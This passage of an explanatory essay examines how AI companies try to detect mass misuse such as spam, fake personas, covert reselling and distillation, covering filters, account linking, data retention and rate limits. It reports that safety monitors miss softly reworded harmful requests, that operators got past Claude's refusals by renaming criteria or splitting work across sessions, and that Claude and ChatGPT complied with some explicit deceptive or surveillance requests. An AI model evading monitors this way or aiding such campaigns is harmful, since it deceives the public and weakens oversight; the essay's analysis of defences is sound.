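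The texts in that experiment were openly harmful, in categories such as graphic violence. A scammer's cheerful chat about earning money from TikTok likes would probably get through far more often. Chu and colleagues found that telling the models to check for safety first substantially reduced the harmful output, but such a check only works when the text contains something recognizably harmful. Blanket refusal would also harm people with legitimate requests, since a police officer, a content moderator or the recipient of a threat may need a faithful translation of it.

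### Filters and models make the same mistakes

A separate filter could make up for the model's mistakes, but only by catching requests that the model would otherwise answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that filters are worst at catching those requests.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect wording, all with the same aim. Karne then ran each version eight times on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. Of the 344 requests that it refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer form, 297 still drew at least one answer that two automated judges both rated harmful, measured against the original request.

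Karne then set four text filters so that each flagged 1% of a sample of ordinary requests. Among the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the weakest filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 4% and the strongest, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 55%. All four caught a larger share of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, more than six times as large for Llama Guard 3. Monitors that read the model's internal activity instead of the text had the same weakness. Combining two monitors barely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests.

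These figures can be applied to the invented service, whose filter also flagged 1% of honest requests. With gpt-oss-safeguard's 55% catch rate, the filter would flag 1,100 abusive requests a day and the same 9,980 honest ones, so about one flag in ten would be right. With Llama Guard 3's 4% catch rate, its precision would be slightly below the 1% in the original example.

Karne attributes the problem to a shortcut in which the model and the filters both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they treat polite requests as safer. Training can correct some of this. After Karne retrained one filter, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, its catch rate on the requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%.

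Retraining the filter would probably help less against mass campaigns. The retrained filter learned to recognise the dangerous aim behind an indirect request, but AkiraBot's harm came from the number of businesses it targeted, which no single prompt indicated. Karne's test sets cover requests for harmful material rather than bulk marketing, so the catch rates for real spam prompts could well be lower than any of these.

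### What refusal does achieve

Refusal is most useful when an operator puts the whole scheme into one request. A model can decline to write 200 five-star reviews of a kettle, each by a different imaginary buyer, because operators are far more likely than honest users to ask for this. Very few honest people would need such reviews, among them researchers like Meng and colleagues, so refusing does little harm.

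Anthropic reports several refusals of this kind. Claude declined to generate large numbers of fake personas for a Chinese government-aligned operation that was tracking and recruiting Uyghurs in Syria. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran. But the safeguards worked less consistently once that user split the project into small pieces spread over later sessions.

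A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia is the best example of both the value and the limits of refusal. Anthropic linked it to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operator used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and made each one behave like a real person's account for a while before using it. The platform also used census data and millions of voter records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, particularly over race, religion and royalty. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

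Claude refused some of this work, in whole or in part, at several points. It identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. Each time, according to Anthropic, the operator negotiated cleaner wording and kept building towards the same capability. The refusals may have blocked particular documents and delayed the operator, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much, but they did not end the project. Anthropic's detection systems found the account, and the company banned it.

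The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to score a radio station's staff. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political bias, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. A refused request followed by a politer version is more suspicious than either alone, so refusals can still help a company that tracks what each account does next.

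Models sometimes comply even when the request openly describes the scheme. In Kenya, an operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political tweets that would look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people rather than a coordinated campaign, and Claude wrote them. The Bayes argument does not justify this, because the deception was explicit in the request. The operator also used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands, so a stricter model would also have refused some commercial work. That seems acceptable, since disguised advertising misleads readers too.

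ChatGPT has had similar lapses. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tested it with 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, including ones for networks of fake accounts and for a flood of content to undermine a strike. ChatGPT complied with eight (44%). In one reply, it said it could not help to identify or suppress dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would find the organisers of a protest. Eighteen requests are too few to establish a reliable rate, but these were explicit enough for a model to refuse without knowing anything more about the sender.

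Even if a model refused consistently, the operator could switch to another. Anthropic describes a platform for virologists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse them. Spammers have an easier task, because a sales message doesn't need a leading model. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) found that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented person. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting and disrupting campaigns.

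### One answer for everyone who might ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training, offers a different approach to single requests. Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, it can imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the answer that would be best across the whole group. Claude is then setting a policy, so it doesn't have to guess whether this particular sender is honest.

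Claude's policy is to refuse serious help with making biological weapons, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because helping one malicious person could cause so much harm.

The same reasoning gives the opposite result for a sales message. If 0.2% of senders are abusive, 499 are honest for each abusive one. Refusing everyone makes sense only if answering the abusive sender does more harm than answering the other 499 does good. One unwanted advertisement does very little harm, so Claude should write the message for everyone, including spammers.

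This calculation takes the scale of the abuse into account, at least for spam. If every message causes about the same small nuisance, the harm from all 2,000 abusive requests in the example is 2,000 times the harm from one, and the benefit to honest users grows in the same way. The calculation fails when one operator posts seven tweets as seven strangers, because the harm of the seventh depends on the other six. Claude can't work out the right answer to a request for one tweet without knowing what else the same person has asked for and where it will appear.

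Other parts of the constitution also favour answering. Anthropic does not want Claude to assume bad intent unnecessarily or misjudge a request because of superficial features, and it wants businesses to be able to use Claude for many tasks without always explaining why. These instructions are sensible because so few requests are abusive, but they also make it easier to run a campaign whose requests look ordinary.

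The idea is more helpful when Claude can do something other than fully comply or refuse. The best policy may be a response that barely affects honest senders but makes abuse much harder. The constitution has a rule like this for personas. Claude may play a character, but it should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, and a business cannot switch this protection off. An honest companion app loses very little, because its users already know they are talking to a machine. For the fake dating apps, one truthful reply could have lost a paying customer, and Claude would not have needed to know which sort of app it was working for.

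The rule did not stop the studio, which had told its personas never to disclose that they were automated. Anthropic does not say how many users asked whether they were talking to a real person, or what Claude told them. The studio kept a record of users who had become suspicious, so some of them probably did ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. Researchers could test this rule by giving Claude a similar system prompt, having simulated users sincerely ask whether they are talking to a human, and counting how often it claims to be one.

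## Deciding what counts as one actor and what records to keep

A tweet that is harmless alone may do harm because the same person has asked for six others, so a company looking for campaigns has to decide whose requests belong together and judge them as a group. Its billing records suggest some ways to group requests, such as by API key or by paying customer, but an operator may not fit any of these groups, since thousands of honest people may send requests through one key and a single operator may hold thousands of accounts.

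| Unit | What a monitor can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Everything the user and the model wrote in one exchange | Repetition elsewhere, as on the fake dating apps |
| API key | All requests from one piece of software, such as AkiraBot's repeated instruction | The operator's other keys, or a thief using somebody else's |
| Account | One login's activity over time | Several people sharing the login, or one person with many logins |
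| Paying organisation | All the keys and staff accounts that one customer pays for | One abusive user among thousands of honest ones |
| End user of a customer's app | One person's activity inside that app | The same person in another app or under a new name |
| Linked group of accounts | Accounts with the same payment details, network address or other traces | Operators who leave no common traces |

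The choice of what to count as one actor can determine whether a campaign is visible. If an app has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, except for one spammer who sends 200, the spammer makes up about 0.1% of the traffic. The app as a whole looks like an ordinary business, but the spammer stands out in a list of its users. If AkiraBot's operator had divided its 2,000 to 3,000 daily requests among 1,000 accounts, each account would have made two or three a day, and nobody could have recognised the campaign without combining the accounts.

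The owner of a key may not be the person using it. Anthropic describes criminals, probably affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key makes sense, but banning its owner would punish the victim of the theft.

### Users the AI company never meets

When a business builds an app on an AI company's model, the app's users have accounts with the business but not with the AI company. OpenAI therefore asks these businesses to attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making this code by hashing the username or email address. A hash function always turns the same input into the same string, so OpenAI can tell that one person sent 500 requests without receiving their name. For visitors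 who have not logged in, the business can send a session code instead, but then anyone who starts a new session looks like a new person.

With user identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the app's other users. Its current documentation on safety checks says it may hold back a suspicious user's answer while it runs more checks, and that it blocks the user's identifier from its models after a violation it is highly confident about. Without identifiers, OpenAI acts against the whole organisation. It sends a warning if the organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high-risk threshold, and cuts off the organisation's access to the model if they continue to do so for a stated time, usually seven days.

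This system has large gaps when it comes to mass campaigns. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and the only grounds it currently names for blocking one are risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI also leaves it to customers to stop a blocked person from registering again. It advises them to require a login and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further.

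The biggest weakness is that the customer makes up the identifiers. A dishonest customer could send a new one with every message, and the AI company would see what looked like many people who had each asked for one thing. So identifiers help find an abusive user of an honest app, but they would not have exposed the dating-app studio, which was itself the operator.

Honest intermediaries can pass the codes along. Vercel, whose gateway connects developers' software to AI models, lets developers attach the end user's code to each request. A covert reseller has no reason to offer this, because its customers are often people the AI company would turn away.

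### One account with more than a dozen customers

Anthropic found an account that someone had used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The user had opened the account shortly before with a randomly generated email address and connected through American servers that hid their location. The logins came through proxies that a banned account farm, a bulk supplier of accounts, had also used.

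The account turned out to belong to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of these customers produced the grant application in about an hour.

The actor in this case is hard to identify. If Anthropic is worried about the research, the actor is the scientist. If it is worried about hidden access, the actor is the reseller, or whoever supplies the reseller with accounts. Banning the account interrupts all of them, along with any customers whose only offence was buying access from the reseller. But the scientist can go to another reseller, and the reseller can open another account. The developer of the virology platform described earlier was back within days of a ban.

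Account-level monitoring also works poorly here. If a dozen unrelated people use a reseller's account, the summary reports of Sumers and colleagues would combine their work into a profile of a single user.

Anthropic links related accounts. It uses metadata (information about accounts and requests other than their text) to find accounts that belong to reseller networks. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic so it can act against everything that organisation holds. In the case of the dating apps, it banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and the accounts of the studio's own employees.

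The strength of a link between two accounts depends on how often unrelated customers would share the same feature by chance. Two unrelated customers rarely pay with the same card, but everyone at a university may appear to have the same network address. Even rare coincidences can produce many false links on a large service, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2). If a feature matches by chance in one unrelated pair in a million, the service will find about 5,000 false links, and each one could attach a whole group of honest customers to a spammer.

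Requiring two matching features would remove nearly all of these errors if the features were independent, but they often aren't. Colleagues in one office, for example, may share both a payment card and a network address. A stricter test also makes it easier for operators to escape detection by varying their details. Some of the networks Anthropic describes used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which leave fewer traces to match.

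Links between accounts may also identify only the reseller, not its customers. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers. Anyone who treated those accounts as one actor would have attributed all three companies' requests to a single company.

### What a thousand fake accounts cost

An operator also needs accounts on the platforms that will carry the messages. Most platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number, and vendors sell these codes for use in setting up fake accounts. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which lists the prices of codes for more than 500 platforms and draws on four large vendors at a time.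 *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, analyses a year of the index's data, to July 2025.

The cost of 1,000 accounts is simply 1,000 times the average price of one verification:

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 | $260 |
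| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| X, all countries | $0.10 | $100 |
| TikTok, all countries | $0.11 | $110 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 | $120 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | $890 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $1,020 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, 1,000 working accounts would take about 4,800 attempts with the first vendor and 1,100 with the second, or roughly $1,240 and $290 at the average American price. The real difference is probably smaller, because the more reliable verifications need a physical SIM card and tend to cost more.

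Even the higher of those sums is small for a business. One customer paying AkiraBot's $30 a month would cover 300 verifications on X, so losing an account hardly matters if the operator loses only the verification. The same $30 would buy six verifications at the average Japanese price.

A fake account needs more than verification to be convincing, though. The reach of the Fish Food tweets depended on the accounts' followings, which a ten-cent verification doesn't provide. The published prices also cover only social and commercial platforms, so they don't show what a fake account with an AI company costs.

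Political demand seems to push up the price of some accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. On both apps, other users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a citizen of another. They suspect that influence campaigns caused the rises, but the prices alone can't show who was buying. The rise added $107 to the price of 1,000 Telegram accounts, which is unlikely to have deterred buyers.

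### Asking for a passport

A person can get a second phone number far more easily than a second passport. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation with a government ID. In April 2025 the limit was one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). An operator who wanted 1,000 verified accounts would now need 1,000 people's documents, real or well forged.

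But OpenAI asks customers for verification only before they use certain products, features or models, and customers who fail can keep the access they already have. Spammers can often do without the restricted models. AkiraBot, for example, ran on one of OpenAI's cheapest models.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks. Individuals provide a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations also provide a registration number. Anthropic can also require verification when it detects signs that somebody is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans account holders who fail. This seems a better way to catch resellers than checking everyone, because most honest users never have to show ID.

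An identity check establishes who opened the account, which may not be who is using it. A reseller with a genuine passport could pass the check and then let a dozen strangers use the account. Anthropic could still use the reseller's name to link this account to the next one they open.

The checks also create sensitive records. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its own systems, though its staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

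### How long to keep the conversations

A company can connect this week's requests with last week's only if it has kept some record of last week's. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier results. At AkiraBot's estimated rate, 30 days of logs would hold 60,000 to 90,000 requests, more than enough to show the repeated instruction. But an operator who generated one batch of comments every two months would never have two batches in the logs at once.

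Companies keep some conversations for much longer. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a chat as a violation, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. This is little help against aggregate harm, because classifiers are unlikely to flag a friendly sales message, so it is deleted with the ordinary records.

AI companies keep no ordinary records for some business customers. Under *zero data retention*, the company doesn't keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems it has used for these customers judge each interaction individually, so, like refusals, they can miss harm that builds up across many interactions. The virology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking, and after Anthropic banned the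 developer's accounts, those users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to be unpopular and a real risk to its business. Anthropic's willingness to risk losing customers makes its argument more believable.

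The argument also holds for mass campaigns, but the rule hardly affects them because it leaves Anthropic's other models under their existing terms, and those models are good enough to write spam. Apart from one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved models outside the rule. This may change, since the rule was less than three months old when the reporting period ended.

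### The case against keeping them

Many of the objections to data retention come from customers who handle confidential material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that businesses in regulated industries found it difficult to use models with data retention. Trusting Anthropic's intentions doesn't remove these businesses' obligations. Adding a company that stores their data may mean notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. They also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports.

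The law also limits record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. Preventing abuse is a legitimate purpose, but that doesn't settle whether it requires keeping records for 30 days or two years, or keeping everyone's conversations or only a sample. The GDPR may still cover records in which codes replace names, if somebody can connect the codes with people.

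Stored conversations can also outlast the promised period. In its response to The New York Times' demands for data, OpenAI says it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Customers can't know in advance when a court will require this. Deleting the text immediately is the only firm protection, but it also destroys the evidence of a campaign.

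Keeping records also creates a broader risk of surveillance. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. The few that were not may well have justified the search, but it shows how much an AI company can learn about people who have done nothing wrong. The same records would be valuable to a government looking for dissidents or a competitor looking for trade secrets.

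Anthropic limits who can read the data it keeps under the 30-day rule. By default no employee can, and when an automated system flags something, only a small group of approved reviewers may look. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. These limits protect well against a curious employee, but not against a court order to hand over the records.

### Monitoring without reading the conversations

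Both companies now propose to look for patterns while the customer keeps control of the conversations. OpenAI announced its system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems compare related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations, for example to appeal a decision.

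Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which its automated systems analyse a rolling window of data that can sit in the customer's own cloud storage. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed this temporary option in late November. The exception is a considerable concession because Anthropic had described retention on these models as essential, but Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse.

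These designs suit a bank that worries about a stolen key or a rogue employee. They would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model. Under Anthropic's design, the dating-app studio would have received the warnings about its own fraud. OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on, but without the text its staff would struggle to tell a fraudulent companion app from an honest one. Both companies restrict the arrangements to eligible customers, so they have to rely on vetting those customers to prevent much of the misuse that monitoring would otherwise catch.

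It is also unclear how well either system could link an operator's accounts at different customers. Both announcements mention threats that spread across accounts, but neither explains whether the automated systems can compare one customer's stored conversations with another's.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that detecting misuse without retaining business data is feasible and that the hard part is verification. Gogia says any system that detects behaviour over time has to remember something, so the disagreement is about how much original text to keep and who should hold it. An AI company that has only an alert depends on the customer to check whether the alert was right. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warns that detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the material.

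As a compromise, a model can summarize each conversation, leaving out names and other private details, so that the summaries can be compared. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, works this way. Analysts see far less of users' private lives, but a model still has to process the original conversations, and a series of summaries tied to one account can reveal a lot about its owner, such as an illness or a divorce. Reviewers also need the original to check an accusation, because a summary can be wrong.

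Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, go further and propose monitoring without profiling users, tracking individuals across sessions or storing text. Analysts would watch overall signals, such as a jump in the volume of output or the same structure appearing in many unrelated places. They have not tested the idea on real campaigns, and they say it is not meant to identify who is responsible. An AI company could use it to learn that somebody was probably running a campaign like AkiraBot's, but would need more intrusive records to find the account and shut it down.

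## Setting limits on volume

A company can count an account's requests without reading them, so it can limit volume even for customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. Rewording the messages doesn't change the count. But many honest businesses send far more requests than a spammer needs, so it is hard to choose a limit that stops spammers without blocking those businesses.

### Limits and alarms

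A *rate limit* is the maximum number of requests a service accepts in a given time. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses a method called a token bucket. The tokens are permits, unrelated to the word fragments that models process. Each request uses one permit, and the bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. If the bucket is empty, the request fails.

Suppose a bucket holds 60 permits and gains one per second. A program that has been idle sends 100 requests at once. The first 60 succeed and the other 40 fail. Ten seconds later the bucket holds ten permits, so ten of the failed requests will succeed if the program sends them again. In general:

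most requests in a period = size of bucket + refill rate × length of period

That gives 120 requests in the first minute (60 + 60) and 86,460 in the first day (60 + 86,400). The size of the bucket matters in a short burst, but the total over a day depends almost entirely on the refill rate, so a spam program that can wait loses very little.

A *volume alarm* lets the requests through and alerts a reviewer. It can compare an account's volume with a fixed number or with the account's own past volume. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a limit that is too low interrupts an honest customer's business, so a company can set its alarm well below its limit. OpenAI suggests both limits and alarms to businesses that build apps on its models. They can cap what each user does in a day, week or month, and then either cut off anyone who goes over or review that user by hand. OpenAI also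 advises them to consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers.

### What the published limits allow

Anthropic sets its standard limits by tier, and customers move up as they build a history of use:

| Tier | Requests per minute, depending on the model | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 to 4,000 | $500 |
| Build | 5,000 to 10,000 | $1,000 |
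| Scale | 10,000 to 13,000 | $200,000 |

Anthropic may start new customers with lower limits, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse. It also limits the number of word fragments per minute.

AkiraBot needed one or two requests a minute. At 1,000 a minute, the lowest figure in the table, its operator could have generated all 420,000 messages in seven hours. Anthropic also accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests, so five batches would have been enough.

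The spending cap is tighter. The 420,000 messages would fit within one month's $500 cap only if each cost less than 0.12 cents. Over seven months, though, the operator could have spent $3,500, or 0.83 cents a message. A patient spammer using a cheap model could probably stay on the lowest standard tier throughout.

OpenAI applies its limits to each organisation and project, and customers can check how many requests they can make on their settings page. Customers move up a tier automatically as they buy more credit, so an operator can get higher limits just by spending more. Respan, a company that writes about managing AI traffic, gives the thresholds for the three paid tiers as $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases.

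OpenAI's guide advises customers who send at least a million input tokens (word fragments) per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, traffic could still grow fivefold in an hour. If AkiraBot's requests contained 500 tokens each, two a minute would total 1,000 tokens, a thousandth of the level at which this advice begins to apply. Anthropic also restricts sharp increases but doesn't publish a figure.

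Both companies say their limits are partly meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI gives the example of someone flooding the API to overload it, and limits this high are much better suited to stopping that than to stopping spam.

### The accounts used to copy Claude

The best public figures on volume per account come from another kind of misuse, covert *distillation*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which companies routinely do with their own models. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing it covertly with Claude, through networks of accounts opened with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards. Many of the requests were ordinary coding or data-analysis tasks, but the developers wanted a large collection of answers, so the harm to Anthropic came from the total. Anthropic also argues that a model copied this way lacks the original's safeguards.

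Anthropic made the first such accusation in February, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These counts are Anthropic's own, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

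According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi instead replayed its users' conversations through Claude after its own model had answered them.

The table compares these cases with AkiraBot and the fake dating apps. The AkiraBot figure again assumes a steady rate, split evenly between the two keys.

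| Case | Division | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| AkiraBot | 420,000 requests ÷ 210 days ÷ 2 keys | 1,000 per key |
| Alibaba, on its peak day | 3,000,000 exchanges ÷ 3,500 accounts | 860 per account |
| Zhipu | 770,609 exchanges ÷ 10 days ÷ 273 accounts | 280 per account |
| Dating apps | 2,360,000 messages ÷ 14 days ÷ 4,700 personas | 36 per persona |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 requests ÷ 20 days ÷ 1,500 accounts | 13 per account |
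| Moonshot | 300,000 requests ÷ 10 days ÷ 5,380 accounts | 6 per account |

The dating-app figure counts messages per invented person, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts generated them. The rate per account could be much higher.

These averages obscure uneven use, because Zhipu rotated through its 273 accounts. If only 27 of them were active on a given day, each would have made about 2,850 requests that day. An alarm based on daily totals could catch those accounts even though the ten-day average seems modest.

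The result also depends on what Anthropic counted. The Zhipu row covers one part of its operation, and Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If the same 273 accounts sent them all, the average rises to about 1,100 per account per day. For Alibaba, Lawfare reports an earlier count by Anthropic of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 per account per day, compared with 860 on the peak day.

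### Looking for a limit that would work

A limit of 500 requests a day would have restricted the average account in the AkiraBot and Alibaba cases. It would also have shut down the legitimate app imagined earlier, whose 10,000 users send about 200,000 requests a day through one customer's account. Restricting Moonshot's average account would require a limit of about five requests a day, which an ordinary user can easily reach in one conversation.

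Operators can also respond by opening more accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its peak day, nearly nine times as many as it used. Zhipu would have needed about 770. Moonshot had 5,380 accounts and would have needed only 300, or about 3,000 with a limit of ten a day.

Counting requests across all of an operator's accounts helps less than one might expect. Moonshot's accounts together made about 21 requests a minute, which is unremarkable for a business. Alibaba's peaked at about 2,080 a minute, but under Anthropic's current request limits, three customers on the Start tier could send that many to the models Alibaba was using. Long answers would use up other allowances before the request limit, and spending caps would soon stop three accounts, but request limits alone can't explain why Alibaba needed thousands of accounts.

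The accounts were more likely meant to hide who was using Claude and to keep access after bans. Anthropic does not offer its service in China, and it says that after it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba switched to a second. An honest business has little reason to divide its traffic among thousands of false identities. The number of linked accounts is much better evidence of abuse than the number of requests, but Anthropic has to find the links first.

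Some copying produces no unusual volume. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Each of those users may have been asking for help with their own work. Limiting them would have punished people who didn't know anyone was selling their conversations.

A limit that rises with an account's history is the most promising of these options. A student's first project can manage with 50 requests a day, while an established business keeps its high allowance. This makes new accounts less useful to a spammer without affecting most honest customers. A spammer can build up an account's history before using it heavily, but that takes time and money. A stolen key gets around the limit because it comes with its owner's allowance, so an alarm that compares each account's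 usage with its own past would work better there. A firm that normally sends 200 requests a day would probably want to know if its account sent 5,000, whatever the reason.

The companies' guides don't include the number of requests honest customers typically send, so outsiders can't calculate how many of those customers a particular limit would stop. An app's owner is better able to work this out for its users. In the earlier example, a cap of 100 requests a day for each user would restrict only the spammer, who sent 200. Caps work best where honest users send similar numbers of requests and rarely need many.

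### A cap on scientific papers

Scientific papers seem to meet that condition, because few researchers finish more than two in a month. arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each submitter to two a month since 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) announced the cap for arXiv as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, and moderators restricted people who went well above it. Monthly submissions had since risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

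Rejected papers count towards the cap, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on the social network Mathstodon. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit. People who mass-produce papers could do the same if they can find enough willing co-authors. How well a per-person cap works therefore depends on how hard it is to add another person. In January, arXiv made that harder by starting to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one.

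In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Both months had 22 weekdays, however. Submissions had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so October looks much like a continuation of that trend.

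This before-and-after comparison shows that the total didn't fall in the cap's first month, but not what it would have been without the cap, which might have been 42,000 or 45,000. arXiv's other new rules also make the cap's effect harder to isolate. Besides the endorsement requirement, arXiv introduced a one-year ban in May for researchers who submit careless AI-written work (Gault, 2026). Authors may still have been adjusting to these rules in October.

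The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap worked. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's outlet, 404 Media, that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Suppose 500 such authors had each been submitting five papers a month and the cap cut them to two. Moderators would have 1,500 fewer poor papers to read each month, but that is less than 4% of all submissions, and a month or two of normal growth would hide the drop.

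arXiv could learn more by following the authors who submitted at least three papers in September. Some of them would have submitted fewer in October anyway, because nobody has an unusually productive month every month. It would therefore need to compare them with equally prolific authors from September 2025 and see whether this year's group fell further. It could also check whether moderators now take less time to deal with everyone else's papers. Any such study should count the honest researchers whom the cap delays, since some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output.

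### Amazon's cap on books

In 2023, Amazon limited people who publish through its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported at the time that Amazon had not yet seen a jump in the number of new titles and expected the limit to affect very few publishers. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the number of new e-books on Amazon at about 140,000 to 150,000 a month in 2023 and 300,000 a month by late 2025.

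Releases doubled under the cap, but the cap was too loose to prevent this. At three titles a day, one account could publish about 90 books a month, so some 3,300 accounts could have supplied all 300,000. Models also became much better at writing books over those two years. For both reasons, the comparison provides almost no evidence about what a strict cap would do.

Not all of the growth was abuse. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that over half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated material. The average book had fewer readers and worse ratings than before, but the number of books with a modest readership rose. Previously published authors also released more than they used to. A cap that simply reduced the number of books would remove some that people wanted to read.

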